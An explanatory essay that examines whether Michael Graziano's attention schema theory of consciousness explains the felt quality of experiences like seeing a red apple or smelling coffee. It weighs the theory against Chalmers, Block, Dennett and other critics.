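# Attention schema theory and the quality of colour and smell experience

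## What has to be explained: attention, awareness and quality

Attention schema theory is a theory of consciousness by the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano. According to the theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, and this model is why people believe and say that they have subjective experience. Critics reply that a model of attention may well explain attention, and may even explain what people say about their experience, but does not explain the redness of red or the smell of coffee.

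The theory has many rivals. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and warn that researchers may talk past each other. The philosopher David Chalmers made much the same complaint in 1995, in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*. He blamed the word "consciousness", which people use for several different things, so a theory of one can be mistaken for a theory of another. Whether Graziano's theory explains redness depends heavily on which of these things we want explained.

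### An apple and a pot of coffee

Suppose a woman is sitting at her kitchen table with a red apple in front of her and a pot of coffee on the stove. The radio is on, and her collar is a little tight. Signals about all of this reach her brain at once.

Attention is the boosting of some of those signals over others. *A conceptual framework for consciousness* (Graziano, 2022) describes it as a process in which one set of signals in the cortex grows stronger while competing signals weaken, and the stronger ones then have much more effect on decisions, memory and behaviour. This definition does not refer to experience. If she turns the apple over to look for bruises, she directs her attention on purpose, and signals about the apple grow stronger while those from the radio weaken. If the coffee boils over, the smell will pull her attention away, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts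 this involuntary kind as attention too. She can also attend to a memory or a worry.

Awareness is a person's subjective experience of something. An apple looks some way to her, and coffee smells some way to her. Psychologists usually measure awareness by asking people whether they saw or smelled the thing. Graziano contrasts a computerised monitoring system, which might report that an object is red, with a person, who claims to experience redness. He also compares the mind to a bucket that holds perceptions, memories and decisions. He wants to explain the bucket, meaning the fact that a person experiences any of these items at all.

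Other authors use "awareness" differently from Graziano. Chalmers proposed keeping it for cognitive functions such as access and report, and using "consciousness" for experience, which is nearly the reverse of Graziano's usage. *Visual attention* notes that most people outside cognitive psychology use "attention" to mean applying the mind to something so as to be aware of it, which makes attention and awareness sound like the same thing.

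Quality is what makes one experience feel different from another. The apple looks red to her, and a Granny Smith next to it would look green. The coffee smells of coffee, not roses.

One can ask three things about the same moment in the kitchen: what her brain has selected, whether she experiences it, and why she experiences it as red and not green. There is some evidence that the brain can select something without the person being aware of it. *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access* describes experiments in which a cue to one eye briefly drew attention in a way specific to that eye, about a tenth of a second later, although participants had done no better than chance when asked which eye a signal had reached. The effect appeared in three separate experiments. But the researchers tested that inability only beforehand, so some participants may have become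 sensitive to the difference during the experiments. Participants were also unaware only of which eye the cue had reached, not of the cue altogether.

Whether awareness can occur without attention is more contested. Defenders of the idea often cite gist perception, the rapid grasp of what kind of scene one is looking at, because some experiments found that a second task did not disturb it. *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, however, reports that a more demanding second task changed both how well people recognised scenes and how gradually their awareness of them built up. This is evidence against awareness being independent of attention, but it does not establish that awareness is impossible without attention.

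Quality and awareness are harder to distinguish, and many people would say it makes no sense to try. Dennett (1991), in *Lovely and Suspect Qualities*, discusses a proposal by the philosopher David Rosenthal that sensory quality can exist without consciousness, so that there could be an unconscious aroma of freshly roasted coffee. Rosenthal rejects the usual intuition that, although coffee molecules can drift through an empty kitchen, the aroma needs somebody there to smell it.

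Blindsight gives the proposal some support. People with damage to the primary visual cortex may insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet some of them guess reliably about the movement or orientation of things there, and the philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, mentions signs that they can tell colours apart. So the brain seems to do some of its sorting of colours without any experience that the person will report. Whether to call the basis for this sorting a "quality" is partly a choice of words.

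### Qualia

Philosophers often discuss quality under the name "qualia" (singular "quale"), and the term has caused a lot of needless disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry separates four uses of it. In the broadest, qualia are simply what an experience is like for the person who has it. Looking at turquoise paint is like something, looking at dull brown paint is like something else, and it is hard to deny that there are qualia in this sense. A narrower and very common use makes them intrinsic features of the experience, features that could change even if what the experience represents stayed the same. On that use, the woman's experience could go on presenting the apple as having exactly the colour it has while its felt character shifted. (The remaining broad-to-narrow step, now mostly of historical interest, makes qualia the properties of inner, non-physical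 pictures.)

The narrowest use of the term "qualia" involves the most assumptions. In *Quining Qualia*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988) lists four properties traditionally attributed to qualia. They are ineffable, since someone looking at an apple cannot tell anyone exactly how it looks to her. They are intrinsic, meaning that they do not consist in relations to anything else. They are private, because no test that another person could run would reveal them. Finally, she knows them directly, without working them out from evidence. Dennett denies that anything has these special properties, but he does not deny that people have conscious experiences or that those experiences have properties of some sort. Someone who says there are no qualia may therefore be denying much less than it seems, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises treating such claims with caution.

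### Access and phenomenal consciousness

Most of the later debate relies on Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples, such as seeing, smelling and being in pain. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning, speech and the rational control of action. Block treats speech as the least important of these because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

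When the woman looks at her apple she normally has both. It looks red to her, and she can also say that it is red, infer that it is ripe and reach for it. Block argues that either could occur without the other. In one of his examples, a person deep in conversation suddenly realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On his reading, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. In the same way, a person in a kitchen can experience the smell of coffee before gaining access to it. For the opposite case, access without experience, Block invents "superblindsight", in which a patient learns to prompt himself so that knowledge of what is in his blind area pops into his thoughts, ready for use, although he has no visual experience of it. Block thinks that no actual patient has this, and he uses the example only to show that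 the idea is coherent.

Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, object that these are not two kinds of consciousness but two conditions that a state must meet to be conscious at all. The information must have a format that could give it a distinctive feel, and other brain systems must have access to it. On this view, the person processed the sound of the drill unconsciously until noon. Ian Phillips, in *In defense of a distinction* (2026), replies that Block's claim may turn out to be factually false, but that nobody can refute it by redefining "consciousness". This seems right. The drill example is weak evidence for experience without access, since the person's testimony comes after the fact, but we cannot learn from a definition what the person experienced that morning.

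Phillips also points to an older distinction, from the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, that is easy to confuse with Block's. Kriegel separates what makes a state conscious at all from what makes it the particular conscious state it is. Both concern phenomenal consciousness. For the apple, the first question is why there is any experience of it, and the second is why the experience is a red one.

### The hard problem and the meta-problem

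Chalmers divides the problems of consciousness into easy ones and a hard one. The easy problems include how a brain discriminates between stimuli, how it focuses attention, and how a person can report on their own mental states. He calls them easy because each concerns a function, which can be explained by finding the mechanism that performs it, though he expects the details to take a century or two. The hard problem is why physical processes in the brain come with any experience at all.

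Chalmers uses a comparison with genes to argue that this is a different sort of problem. Once biologists had shown how DNA stores and passes on hereditary information, nobody who accepted their account could sensibly ask how DNA manages to be a gene, because a gene is just something that stores and passes on that information. A complete account of the woman and her apple would cover how her eyes and brain tell its colour from that of the leaves, how attention boosts the signal, and how she comes to say "red". According to Chalmers, someone could accept all of this and still sensibly ask why she also experiences red, because the account leaves that question unanswered.

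More than twenty years later Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, posed the meta-problem, which is to explain why people think and say that there is a hard problem. People say, for example, that they cannot see how experience could be physical, that a scientist who had only ever seen black and white would learn something new on first seeing red, or that another person might experience red where they experience green. Chalmers treats how many people share these intuitions as an empirical question. Saying such things is behaviour, so if mechanisms in the brain can explain all human behaviour, they can explain this too, and the meta-problem is strictly one of the easy problems.

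To explain why people think there is a hard problem, Chalmers asks for an account that does not mention consciousness at all, or else a reason why no such account is possible. This rules out the answer that people think there is a problem because there is one and they have noticed it. He reports two views of what a successful account would achieve. On the stronger view it would solve or dissolve the hard problem, and on the weaker one it would only limit what a solution could look like.

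Illusionism is the view that experience does not have the special properties that people find in it when they introspect. In a passage quoted in *Are Feels Real?*, the philosopher Keith Frankish grants that people see, taste and feel pain, and that they naturally talk about what this is like. He rejects a theory of what those episodes are, and sets out to explain why the theory is so tempting.

Realism about experience is the view that felt experience exists as such, and that an explanation has to cover the experience itself as well as people's beliefs about it. Chalmers is a realist who thinks consciousness may well not be physical. Eric Schwitzgebel (2016) defends a much more modest realism in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*. He picks out experience by example and takes no stand on whether it is private or simple.

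### Three tasks in explaining redness

Explaining why the apple looks red can mean at least three things, and a theory may do one of them well and another not at all.

The existence task is to explain why she has any experience when she looks at the apple. This is the hard problem of consciousness. It doesn't depend on colour, since the same question would come up if she saw only in greys or smelled the coffee with her eyes shut.

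The similarity task is to explain why red differs from green and resembles orange in the way it does. The particulars of colour matter a great deal here, because a general account of why people are aware of things would not explain why orange sits between red and yellow. Nor would it explain why the smell of coffee seems closer to some smells than to others. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, quoted by Dennett, defines qualia by such relations, as the features of experiences in virtue of which they resemble and differ from one another as they do.

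Part of the similarity task is easy in Chalmers's sense, because telling things apart is a function. Dennett imagines a machine that analyses wine, classifies it and types out a verdict, perhaps more consistently than human tasters. The machine would need some internal ordering of tastes and smells, yet most people feel sure that it would enjoy nothing, a conviction Dennett wants to undermine. In another thought experiment, the inverted spectrum, two people behave alike but their colour experiences are swapped. Philosophers disagree about whether such a swap could keep every similarity and difference between colours in place. If it could, a complete account of those relations would still not explain why the apple looks red to her and not green.

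The simplicity task is to explain why red seems simple and indescribable. Someone describing an apple over the telephone can convey its shape well enough for a friend to draw it, but can say little about its colour except that it is like a tomato's, only darker. The traditional explanation, as Dennett reports it, is that the quality cannot be described because it has no parts. But the fact that red seems simple to someone is a fact about that person's judgements, and we can look for its causes without first deciding whether red is simple. The task is therefore closely related to the meta-problem, and a good answer must explain why sensations seem so mysterious without applying equally to other mental states. Chalmers observes that people can also introspect their beliefs, for instance that Canberra is in Australia, without finding them nearly as mysterious as their sensations, so it is not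 enough to say that the brain represents its own states.

Mudrik and colleagues compare how six theories of consciousness explain what makes information accessible and what determines its content, meaning what makes an experience feel one way rather than another. For attention schema theory, they list the attention schema under access and put a question mark under content. They use the question mark for something that is missing from a theory or not yet developed.

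## How attention schema theory accounts for seeing a red apple

Whether that question mark is warranted for attention schema theory depends on what the theory attributes to the attention schema and what it attributes to the senses. Graziano has published several versions of the theory, which agree more on this point than on some others.

Michael Graziano first set out the idea in a popular book, *God, Soul, Mind, Brain* (2010). According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, other neuroscientists then pressed him to develop it in a peer-reviewed journal, and he did so with his wife, the Princeton psychologist Sabine Kastner. He later wrote two more books, *Consciousness and the Social Brain* (2013) and *Rethinking Consciousness* (2019).

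### A model of other people's attention

*Human consciousness and its relationship to social neuroscience* (Graziano and Kastner, 2011) starts from how people understand each other. In its example, Abel watches Bill look at a coffee cup. In Bill's brain, signals about the cup have won out over competing signals. Abel knows nothing about this competition, but he can predict Bill's behaviour much better if he can tell what Bill is attending to. Graziano and Kastner propose that Abel's brain therefore builds a simple model in which awareness is present, comes from Bill, and is directed at the cup. This model is physically wrong, since nothing travels from Bill to the cup, but it helps Abel keep track of Bill.

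Graziano and Kastner then suppose that Abel and Bill are the same person. When Abel looks at a cup himself, the same machinery models his own attention and places the awareness in him. If asked whether he is aware of the cup, he draws on this model and says yes. *Awareness as a perceptual model of attention* (Graziano and Kastner, 2011), a reply to ten commentaries on the paper, describes awareness of something as the brain's "perceptual metaphor" for processing it deeply and attentively.

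They say "perceptual" because Bill simply strikes Abel as aware of the cup, much as the cup strikes Abel as white. Abel does not reason his way to that view. Princeton University's *Unpacking the toolkit of human consciousness* (2014) describes a puppet called Kevin, who jokes about living on Graziano's hand. People know that a puppet has no mind, but they still get a strong impression that it has one.

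Later papers give more weight to another use for such a model, which is controlling one's own attention. In 2022 Graziano wrote that the original purpose of the proposal was to explain how skilfully people direct their attention, not to explain consciousness. This is hard to reconcile with the 2011 paper, which is about consciousness from its title onwards, and with *Understanding Consciousness by Building It*, a chapter in which he and his colleague Taylor Webb say that they came to the theory by thinking about social perception. The order of discovery doesn't affect whether the theory is true, but the two uses play different roles in it. Predicting other people gives a brain a reason to model their attention, whereas controlling its own attention gives it a reason to model that attention continuously, even in an animal with hardly any social life.

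### The body schema and the control of attention

The argument from control relies on an analogy with the body schema, the brain's running model of the body. A person with her eyes shut can say that her arm is raised. Graziano (2020), in *Consciousness and the attention schema*, writes that the arm's part of this model includes the arm's overall shape, how its joints move, its inertia, and what is likely to happen if the brain issues a given command. The model leaves out the attachment points of individual muscles and the proteins that make them contract, because those details wouldn't help a person reach for a cup. The model can also be wrong. It may persist after an amputation, leaving the patient with a phantom limb.

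Errors in the model lead to errors in control. *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) gives the example of a person whose hand is nudged towards a cup without their body schema registering the change. The person then reaches too far and may knock the cup over. Engineers design control systems on the same principle, that a controller works better when it has a model of what it controls.

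Attention needs controlling too, and outside events disturb it much as a push disturbs an arm. When the woman in the kitchen checks her apple for bruises with the radio on, it would help if her brain kept track of where her attention was and what was pulling at it. On Graziano's account, the attention schema would include information about her attention rather than about the apple, such as whether something drew her attention or she directed it herself, how wide and intense it is, whether a distraction is taking part of it, and how it is likely to affect her memory and her next movement.

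In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published what people now call the Good Regulator theorem. Rorot (2021), in *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, states it as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Graziano has used both this claim and the much weaker one that a regulator does better with a model. But a regulator might count as a model in the theorem's sense merely because its states correspond to those of the system. Attention schema theory also requires a description of attention that thought and speech can draw on, and only experiments can tell us whether brains contain one.

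Something can be present in the brain without the person being able to report it. Graziano's example is blood flow, which forms an intricate, constantly changing pattern in the brain. Nobody can introspect and describe that pattern, apparently because the brain builds no model of it that higher cognition can access.

Attention schema theory attributes reports of awareness to the brain's model of its own attention, though Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, agree that the brain probably models its memory and decisions too. They single out attention because awareness and attention rarely occur separately, whereas a person can be just as aware while recalling a holiday, choosing a shirt or idly looking out of the window. Awareness and attention are also alike in that each has a target, belongs to somebody, comes in degrees, covers only a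 little of what is available at any moment, and can apply to a sight, a sound, a thought or a feeling.

### Self, attention and apple

In their 2015 paper, Graziano and Webb apply attention schema theory to a person looking at an apple and write the result as S+A+V. V is the visual information about the apple's shape, colour and location. S is the person's model of herself as a body and an agent. A is the attention schema, which models the relation between her and the apple.

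Each part supports different reports. With V alone, the woman could say that there is an apple and that it is round and red. S would let her say how her arms are positioned. Only A contains information about awareness. She can say "I am aware of the apple" only if her brain has joined all three into one larger model.

The chapter makes the same point with an imaginary robot that Graziano and Webb build piece by piece. With only a visual model of an apple and a language system that can search it, the robot can say that there is an apple and that it is red. It cannot say whether it is aware of the apple, because it has no information about awareness or itself. With a self-model added, it can describe itself but not its relationship to the apple. Once it also has a model of its attention, it can say that it has a "mental possession" of the apple. When its builders ask about the physical properties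 of this possession, it replies that the possession exists somewhere inside it but has no physical properties to describe.

Graziano and Webb's robot example makes a good case that nobody can report awareness without some information about awareness. It does not show that this information comes from a model of attention, because they assumed this in deciding what the robot says.

The scheme also accounts for cases in which attention occurs without awareness, or awareness without attention. If a faint cue draws someone's attention and A fails to register this, she attends to the cue without being aware of it. If her brain instead mistakenly attached A to something she wasn't attending to, she would be aware of it without attention. In their 2015 paper, Graziano and Webb write that this could happen but probably seldom does. The brain may need attention to join V to A, and even if it joined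 them without attention, signals about the unattended object would be weak, so she would have trouble reporting it.

### From attention to speech

In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) presents the theory as a chain of four items that begins with a real thing and ends with what a person says about it. He goes through the chain first for the apple and then for the experience of it.

| Item | "There's a red apple" | "I have an experience of it" |
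|---|---|---|
| 1. Real thing | The apple and the light it reflects | Attention to the apple |
| 2. Automatic model | Visual model of the apple | Attention schema |
| 3. Higher cognition | The thought that a red apple is there | The thought that an experience is present |
| 4. Speech | The words | The words |

The visual model has less detail than the apple, the thought has less than the model, and the words have less than the thought. The woman cannot control item 2, so she cannot decide to see a banana instead. According to Graziano, she cannot decide to do without the attention schema either, which would explain why awareness doesn't feel like a theory she happens to hold.

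The chain for the apple is ordinary neuroscience, and the second column contains the hypothesis. Graziano argues that Items 2, 3 and 4 must exist in some form, because people do say that they have experiences, and asks what Item 1 could be. He considers six answers, including a non-physical essence, nothing at all, and the degree to which the brain integrates its information. He says a good candidate must be able to affect neurons, must at least roughly resemble the experience people describe, and must change when their reports change. He thinks attention meets all three conditions.

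It is hard to see how anyone could report something without information about it in the brain, but the step that identifies Item 1 as attention is less secure. It is an empirical hypothesis, and Graziano qualifies it in the same article. He ends by preferring a broader Item 1, the "deep, selective processing" of information, and treats attention as one aspect of it. He also uses the chain to argue against realists about experience.

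### Why attention would seem non-physical

Suppose someone asks a woman looking at a red apple to describe her awareness of the apple rather than the apple itself. According to the theory, her answer comes from her attention schema, her brain's simplified model of its own attention. The schema represents attention as selecting one thing from many and letting her know about it, remember it and act on it. It leaves out neurons and the way signals suppress one another, because those details would not help her brain control attention. She therefore describes her mind as having taken hold of the apple, but she can't say what that hold consists of.

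This explanation has a gap, because a model that contains nothing about mechanism is different from a model that represents something as having no mechanism. The body schema leaves out the muscle proteins, but nobody concludes that arms are not physical. Graziano and Webb do not keep this distinction. Their chapter first says that the attention schema leaves out physical mechanism, and a few lines later says that what the schema describes is physically incoherent.

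The robot suggests a way to close the gap. Its models of the apple and of its own body contain physical properties, so it knows what a physical property is. When it searches its model of attention for such properties, it finds none to report. On this reading, higher cognition, at Item 3, reaches the verdict "non-physical" by comparing one model with another. The body schema would not lead to that verdict because it includes size, shape and position. This seems to me easier to defend than the idea that the attention schema itself depicts something ghostly, but it needs one more step, from finding no physical properties to concluding that there are none. People don't always take that step. For example, someone who doesn't know how a radio works doesn't usually conclude that there is nothing inside it.

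Graziano prefers to call awareness a caricature of attention rather than an illusion, and he traces this choice of word to his 2019 book. A caricature is a distorted picture of something real, drawn for a purpose.

### What Bayesian versions add

The philosophers Krzysztof Dołęga and Joe Dewhurst have restated the theory in terms of predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. Rorot reviews their version together with several others. Some errors deserve more trust than others, and the measure of this is precision, the inverse of a signal's variance:

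precision = 1 / variance

A signal with half the variance therefore has twice the precision. On this view, attending to something means assigning high precision to signals about it, so that they count for more when the brain revises its picture of the world. When the woman looks for bruises, signals from the apple's skin gain precision and signals from the radio lose it. The brain has to estimate the right precisions, and it needs a model of them to control them. In the Bayesian version, this model is the attention schema.

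The restatement also gives a reason for the schema to be sketchy. In this framework the brain minimises a quantity called free energy, which one can write as

free energy = complexity − accuracy

Accuracy is how closely the model's predictions match what happens. Complexity is how far the brain's current estimate of what is causing its input differs from its general model of such causes, where both are probability distributions. A schema that tracked every competing signal would add a great deal of complexity for a little accuracy, and it would start fitting noise. Graziano had said the brain has no use for the extra detail. Dołęga and Dewhurst can say the detail would make the model worse, so the sparseness follows from the framework instead of being an extra assumption. This is a gain, but it depends on accepting predictive processing, and it doesn't explain why this particular sparse model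 should lead anyone to talk about experience.

### Two rival accounts of what adds experience

According to global workspace theory, the woman becomes conscious of the apple when signals about it grow strong enough to spread across the brain and become available for speech, memory and planning. Graziano and colleagues accept this as an account of how she can talk about the apple. But they object that the workspace contains only information about the apple, so they don't see how she would come to say that she also has an experience. They compare the workspace to a soup pot. The visual system adds information about the apple, and a different network adds information about what it is to be conscious. She can claim to experience the apple only when both are in the pot. A defender of global workspace theory could reply that being conscious of the apple just is having information about it in the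 workspace, and that the information about consciousness explains only why people talk about being conscious.

Higher-order theories, which are closer to Graziano's, hold that a person is conscious of the apple when her brain represents its own state of seeing it. In attention schema theory, the brain also represents something it is doing, but the schema represents attention rather than the apple. Graziano and Webb denied in their chapter that the theory depends on higher-order thought. By 2020 Graziano accepted that an attention schema is a kind of higher-order thought, though he added that it is as automatic as vision. He also objects that some higher-order theories don't explain how the right thought produces an experience. His own theory doesn't claim that an experience is produced. It holds that the person has information describing her as having an experience, and that she thinks and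 speaks accordingly.

A model by the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming, which Rorot also reviews, separates awareness from perceived content especially clearly. It represents awareness as a single variable at a level above the variables for what a person perceives, and this variable registers only whether she is aware, or how much. Being aware of an apple differs from being aware of a hammer, while being unaware of one is very similar to being unaware of the other. Fleming treats attention as only one clue to the variable's value, so he and Graziano disagree about what awareness tracks. But a single variable of this kind cannot represent the difference between red and green, which has to come from the level below.

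### Where the redness is

Graziano's theory also places redness in V. An apple reflects a complicated spectrum of light, and the eyes and visual cortex compress it into the few dimensions that we call colour and assign the result to the apple's surface. Graziano wrote in 2020 that in the sentence "I am aware of X", the attention schema supplies the information behind "am aware of", and other models supply the "I" and the "X". If the woman puts down her red apple and picks up a Granny Smith, V changes from representing red to representing green. In A, only the target and perhaps the intensity change. The same holds if she turns to the smell of the coffee, except that an olfactory model takes the place of V.

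In Graziano's 2022 version of the theory, the brain binds roundness, redness and what he calls "experienceness" into one model of the apple. When the woman's attention moves to the radio, the experienceness drops out, and the visual parts fade because attention is no longer boosting them. If she looks back, her brain rebuilds the whole model. Experienceness thus behaves like another feature of the apple, alongside its colour.

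Graziano and Webb compared awareness with colour in 2015. An apple doesn't have colour in the way that the visual system represents it. It reflects a spectrum of light, from which the brain computes colour as a simpler property. They argue that attention likewise exists, and that the brain computes awareness from it as a simpler property. They use white light as an example. Before Newton, people thought white light was pure and wondered what had cleaned the colours out of it. The question had no answer, because white light is a mixture of colours that the visual system represents as bright and colourless. Graziano and Webb think that asking how the brain generates awareness is the same kind of mistake.

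Graziano and Webb admit that the comparison is imperfect. A colour has a precise location, often a sharp border, and measurable brightness and saturation. Awareness has none of these. It is invisible and seems to be vaguely inside the head, and although the apple may be bright, the act of attending to it is not. The theory can accommodate these differences, since attention itself has no surface or edge for a model to depict. More awkwardly, the comparison treats colour as already understood. Graziano and Webb take colour to be information that allows a person to report that an apple is red, and nobody disputes that the visual system computes such information. But the comparison uses colour to explain awareness, so it does not explain why red looks the way it does.

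In the 2020 article, Graziano tentatively suggests that the qualia of seeing a hamburger, including its colour, belong to the "union" of two models, the visual one and the attention schema. This is the nearest he comes to saying where a felt colour is located. He could mean that the quality is already in the visual model and the schema adds only the person's awareness of it. Rosenthal could accept that, since he allows for qualities that nobody is conscious of. Or Graziano could mean that there is no quality until the two models combine, in which case a blindsight patient who correctly guesses a colour has the visual information but no quale. The word "union" suggests the second reading, but the first fits better with his remark, in the same article, that the theory does not address what makes experiences differ from one another. He does not choose between them. Right after suggesting the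 union, he offers what he calls a more precise version, which is that the system thinks and claims to have a burger quale because higher cognition and speech are drawing on both models at once. This shifts the question from where the quality is to why somebody would think and say that she has it.

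## The objection that the theory explains reports and not redness

Many critics reject this shift of Graziano's, and they make two different complaints. One is that attention schema theory explains why people believe they have experiences but not the experiences themselves. The other is that even as an account of belief, it doesn't explain why red seems the way it does rather than the way green does. A philosopher who thinks only beliefs need explaining can still make the complaint about red, so answering one complaint doesn't answer the other.

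### The 2020 commentaries

*Toward a standard model of consciousness*, by Graziano and his colleagues, drew commentaries from other researchers, and Graziano replied to them together in 2020. He names Rosenthal, Gennaro, Brown and LeDoux, Lane (2020), and Masciari and Carruthers as raising roughly the same objection. In his paraphrase, people really have consciousness, whereas his theory seems to explain only how a machine comes to think and say that it is conscious. One can raise this objection without believing that the mind is non-physical. Rosenthal's theory, for example, is a higher-order theory and so is related to Graziano's.

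Graziano replies that his critics confuse having something with thinking that one has it. Even if the woman looking at her apple has an experience, what she says about it comes from her brain's simplified model, so the experience she describes will differ from the one she has. He and his colleagues had used "i-consciousness" for the information processing that actually goes on, which in his theory is attention, and "m-consciousness" for the mental essence that the brain's model depicts. He compares them to a house and a picture of it on the living-room wall. The owner has lived there for years without noticing that the picture shows the house.

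Rosenthal and the psychologist Susan Blackmore objected that i-consciousness is not consciousness at all. Graziano answered that they had missed the reason for using one word for both, which is that people's reports of m-consciousness derive from i-consciousness. This answer states his theory fairly, but it won't persuade a critic who thinks the experience is a third thing, besides attention and the model of it. That critic would say Graziano has explained why people report experiences such as redness, but not the experiences themselves.

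### The sunset story

Schurger and Graziano (2022), in *Consciousness explained or described?*, concede more. They distinguish a theory, which explains something, from a law, which only describes it. Newton's equation for gravity predicts how strongly two masses attract each other without explaining why they do. Einstein later explained the attraction in terms of curved space-time. By this standard, they argue, global workspace theory and higher-order theories are proposed laws. So is integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system unifies its information. Each states a condition under which experience is supposed to occur without explaining why it should occur then.

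Schurger and Graziano classify attention schema theory as a real theory, because it explains why people are convinced that they have qualia. They grant that critics who might say it therefore doesn't explain consciousness "would be correct, if by 'consciousness' they mean qualia". Graziano (2019), in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, had already written that the theory does not explain how a brain generates subjective experience, only how a machine makes claims about itself.

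A defender of one of the demoted theories could object that attention schema theory earned its higher status by choosing something easier to explain. Schurger and Graziano answer with a story. A community of ancient scholars wants to know how the sun's fire goes out in the west each evening and reignites in the east each morning. One of them, Jake, proposes that the fire never goes out, and that the earth turns and blocks their view of the sun at night. His colleagues could accuse him of cheating, since he has denied what they asked him to explain. But Jake is right, and the original question had no good answer.

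The story shows that changing the question can be progress, but not that this change is. Jake gives up the idea that the fire goes out, but he keeps everything the scholars saw, including the fact that it gets dark. If he had told them that it only seems to get dark, they would have been right to ignore him. The objection therefore depends on which part of the story redness corresponds to. For Schurger and Graziano, the observations are what people believe and say, and qualia are a mistaken theory about them, like the idea that the fire goes out. For a realist, the fact that the apple looks red to somebody is one of the observations, like the darkness. The story can't settle this disagreement, because the scholars all agreed about what they had seen.

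Schurger and Graziano also compare qualia to ghosts. They ask whether anything would be left to explain if somebody had fully explained why people believe in ghosts and every attempt to detect one had failed. They then imagine aliens who have no experience of their own searching human brains for qualia. The aliens find neurons and glia, which account for everything people do, including their talk of qualia. A realist will reply that people have evidence the aliens lack, because a person who sees red knows about the experience from her own case. Schurger and Graziano call this a tautology, equivalent to "I know I have a feeling, because I feel the feeling." That seems too dismissive, since a statement can be trivial to assert and still be true. But a realist who appeals to her own case still needs to explain how the feeling affects what she believes about it.

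### Arrow B

Graziano turned this need into an argument in his 2024 article. He calls the step from neurons to conscious feeling, which the hard problem concerns, Arrow A. Arrow B is the step from the feeling back to the neurons. When the woman says "I have an experience of red", her muscles move because neurons fire, and those neurons fire because others do. If she says it because of her feeling, then at some point the feeling must excite certain neurons and inhibit others in exactly the pattern that encodes the presence of a feeling.

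Graziano argues that for a feeling to affect what people report, neurons would have to respond to the feeling itself, as rods and cones respond to light. Neurons might well respond to an electric field, or to whatever other physical process is supposed to produce the feeling, but that would not be enough. Nobody has found receptors for the feeling itself, which Graziano calls "consciousness Geiger counters" and says sound like pseudoscience. Without them, the brain could produce a magnificent experience that people could no more report than their brain's blood flow, and it would have nothing to do with why they believe in experience or with the features they say it has.

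Graziano then supposes that Arrow B does exist. The woman's knowledge of her feeling would still depend on her brain's model of it, and that model would be simplified, like all the brain's models. Her real experience might differ from her description as much as New York differs from a paper map of New York. He concludes that even the traditional view leads to a kind of illusionism.

If that conclusion is right, it shows only that people may be mistaken about some features of their experience, which many realists already accept. It does little to undermine Schwitzgebel's more modest realism. The argument that a feeling without effects cannot be what we report is a much greater threat to realism.

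### What a realist can answer

Realists who think that experience is physical have the easiest answer. Arrow B is a problem only if the feeling is something further that the physical process gives off and that neurons then have to detect. If seeing red is a certain pattern of brain activity, it affects other neurons in the ordinary way and no special receptor is needed. These realists still face the hard problem, because they have yet to explain why that activity, and not some other, is what it is like to see red.

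Chalmers, who doubts that experience is physical, answers differently. He points out that an explanation can leave out a cause without showing that it has no effect. A programmer can explain a person's behaviour in purely computational terms without mentioning neurons, even though neurons produce the behaviour. Physicists could in principle explain why someone believes there is a table in front of her without using the word "table", and the table would still have caused the belief. Experience might likewise carry out the processes that neuroscience describes from the outside. Arrow B would then have no gap to cross. Chalmers is drawn to this view but admits that it is hard to see how experience could play precisely the role the view requires.

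A realist can also accept that experience has no effects, and hold that laws of nature pair it with brain processes. People would then know about their experiences through direct acquaintance, whatever had caused their beliefs. Graziano's argument is a serious problem for this view, and Chalmers develops a version of it himself.

1. There is an explanation of people's intuitions about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
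2. If so, and if the intuitions are correct, it is a coincidence that they are correct.
3. It is not a coincidence.
4. So the intuitions are not correct.

Someone who thinks experience has no effects must accept the first premise and explain away the luck in the second. She can say that the laws guarantee the match between experience and reports, but then it is lucky that the laws are as they are. Under other laws, a person with the same brain might have had no experience at all, or felt pleasure where people now feel pain, and would have said exactly the same things.

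Finally, a realist can accept Arrow B as Graziano draws it and say that a non-physical experience affects neurons, perhaps through quantum effects. This is a claim about physics that nobody has yet confirmed. Graziano therefore has a strong argument against experiences that have no effects and a serious empirical challenge to experiences that act on the brain from outside, but he has no argument here against experiences that are part of what the brain does.

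### Dennett, Frankish and Blackmore

Illusionists made the opposite complaint in 2020. In Graziano's summary, Dennett, Frankish and Blackmore all asked why he wouldn't admit that his theory is illusionist when it obviously is. In *But AST really is illusionism*, Blackmore (2020) worries that calling the contents of the global workspace a kind of "consciousness" will mislead people, who may imagine that apples, pears and beautiful views were already conscious there before the attention schema modelled anything. It is similarly easy to picture a felt redness that exists in the visual model before anyone is aware of it, and Graziano's claim about the union of the two models can be read that way.

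Graziano doesn't mind the label "illusionism", though he prefers the term "caricature". In 2024 he distinguished "hard illusionism", the view that the brain's model of experience depicts nothing real, from a subtler kind, which holds that the model depicts something real in a distorted way. He doubts hard illusionism because evolution is unlikely to have given almost every human brain a model of something that doesn't exist.

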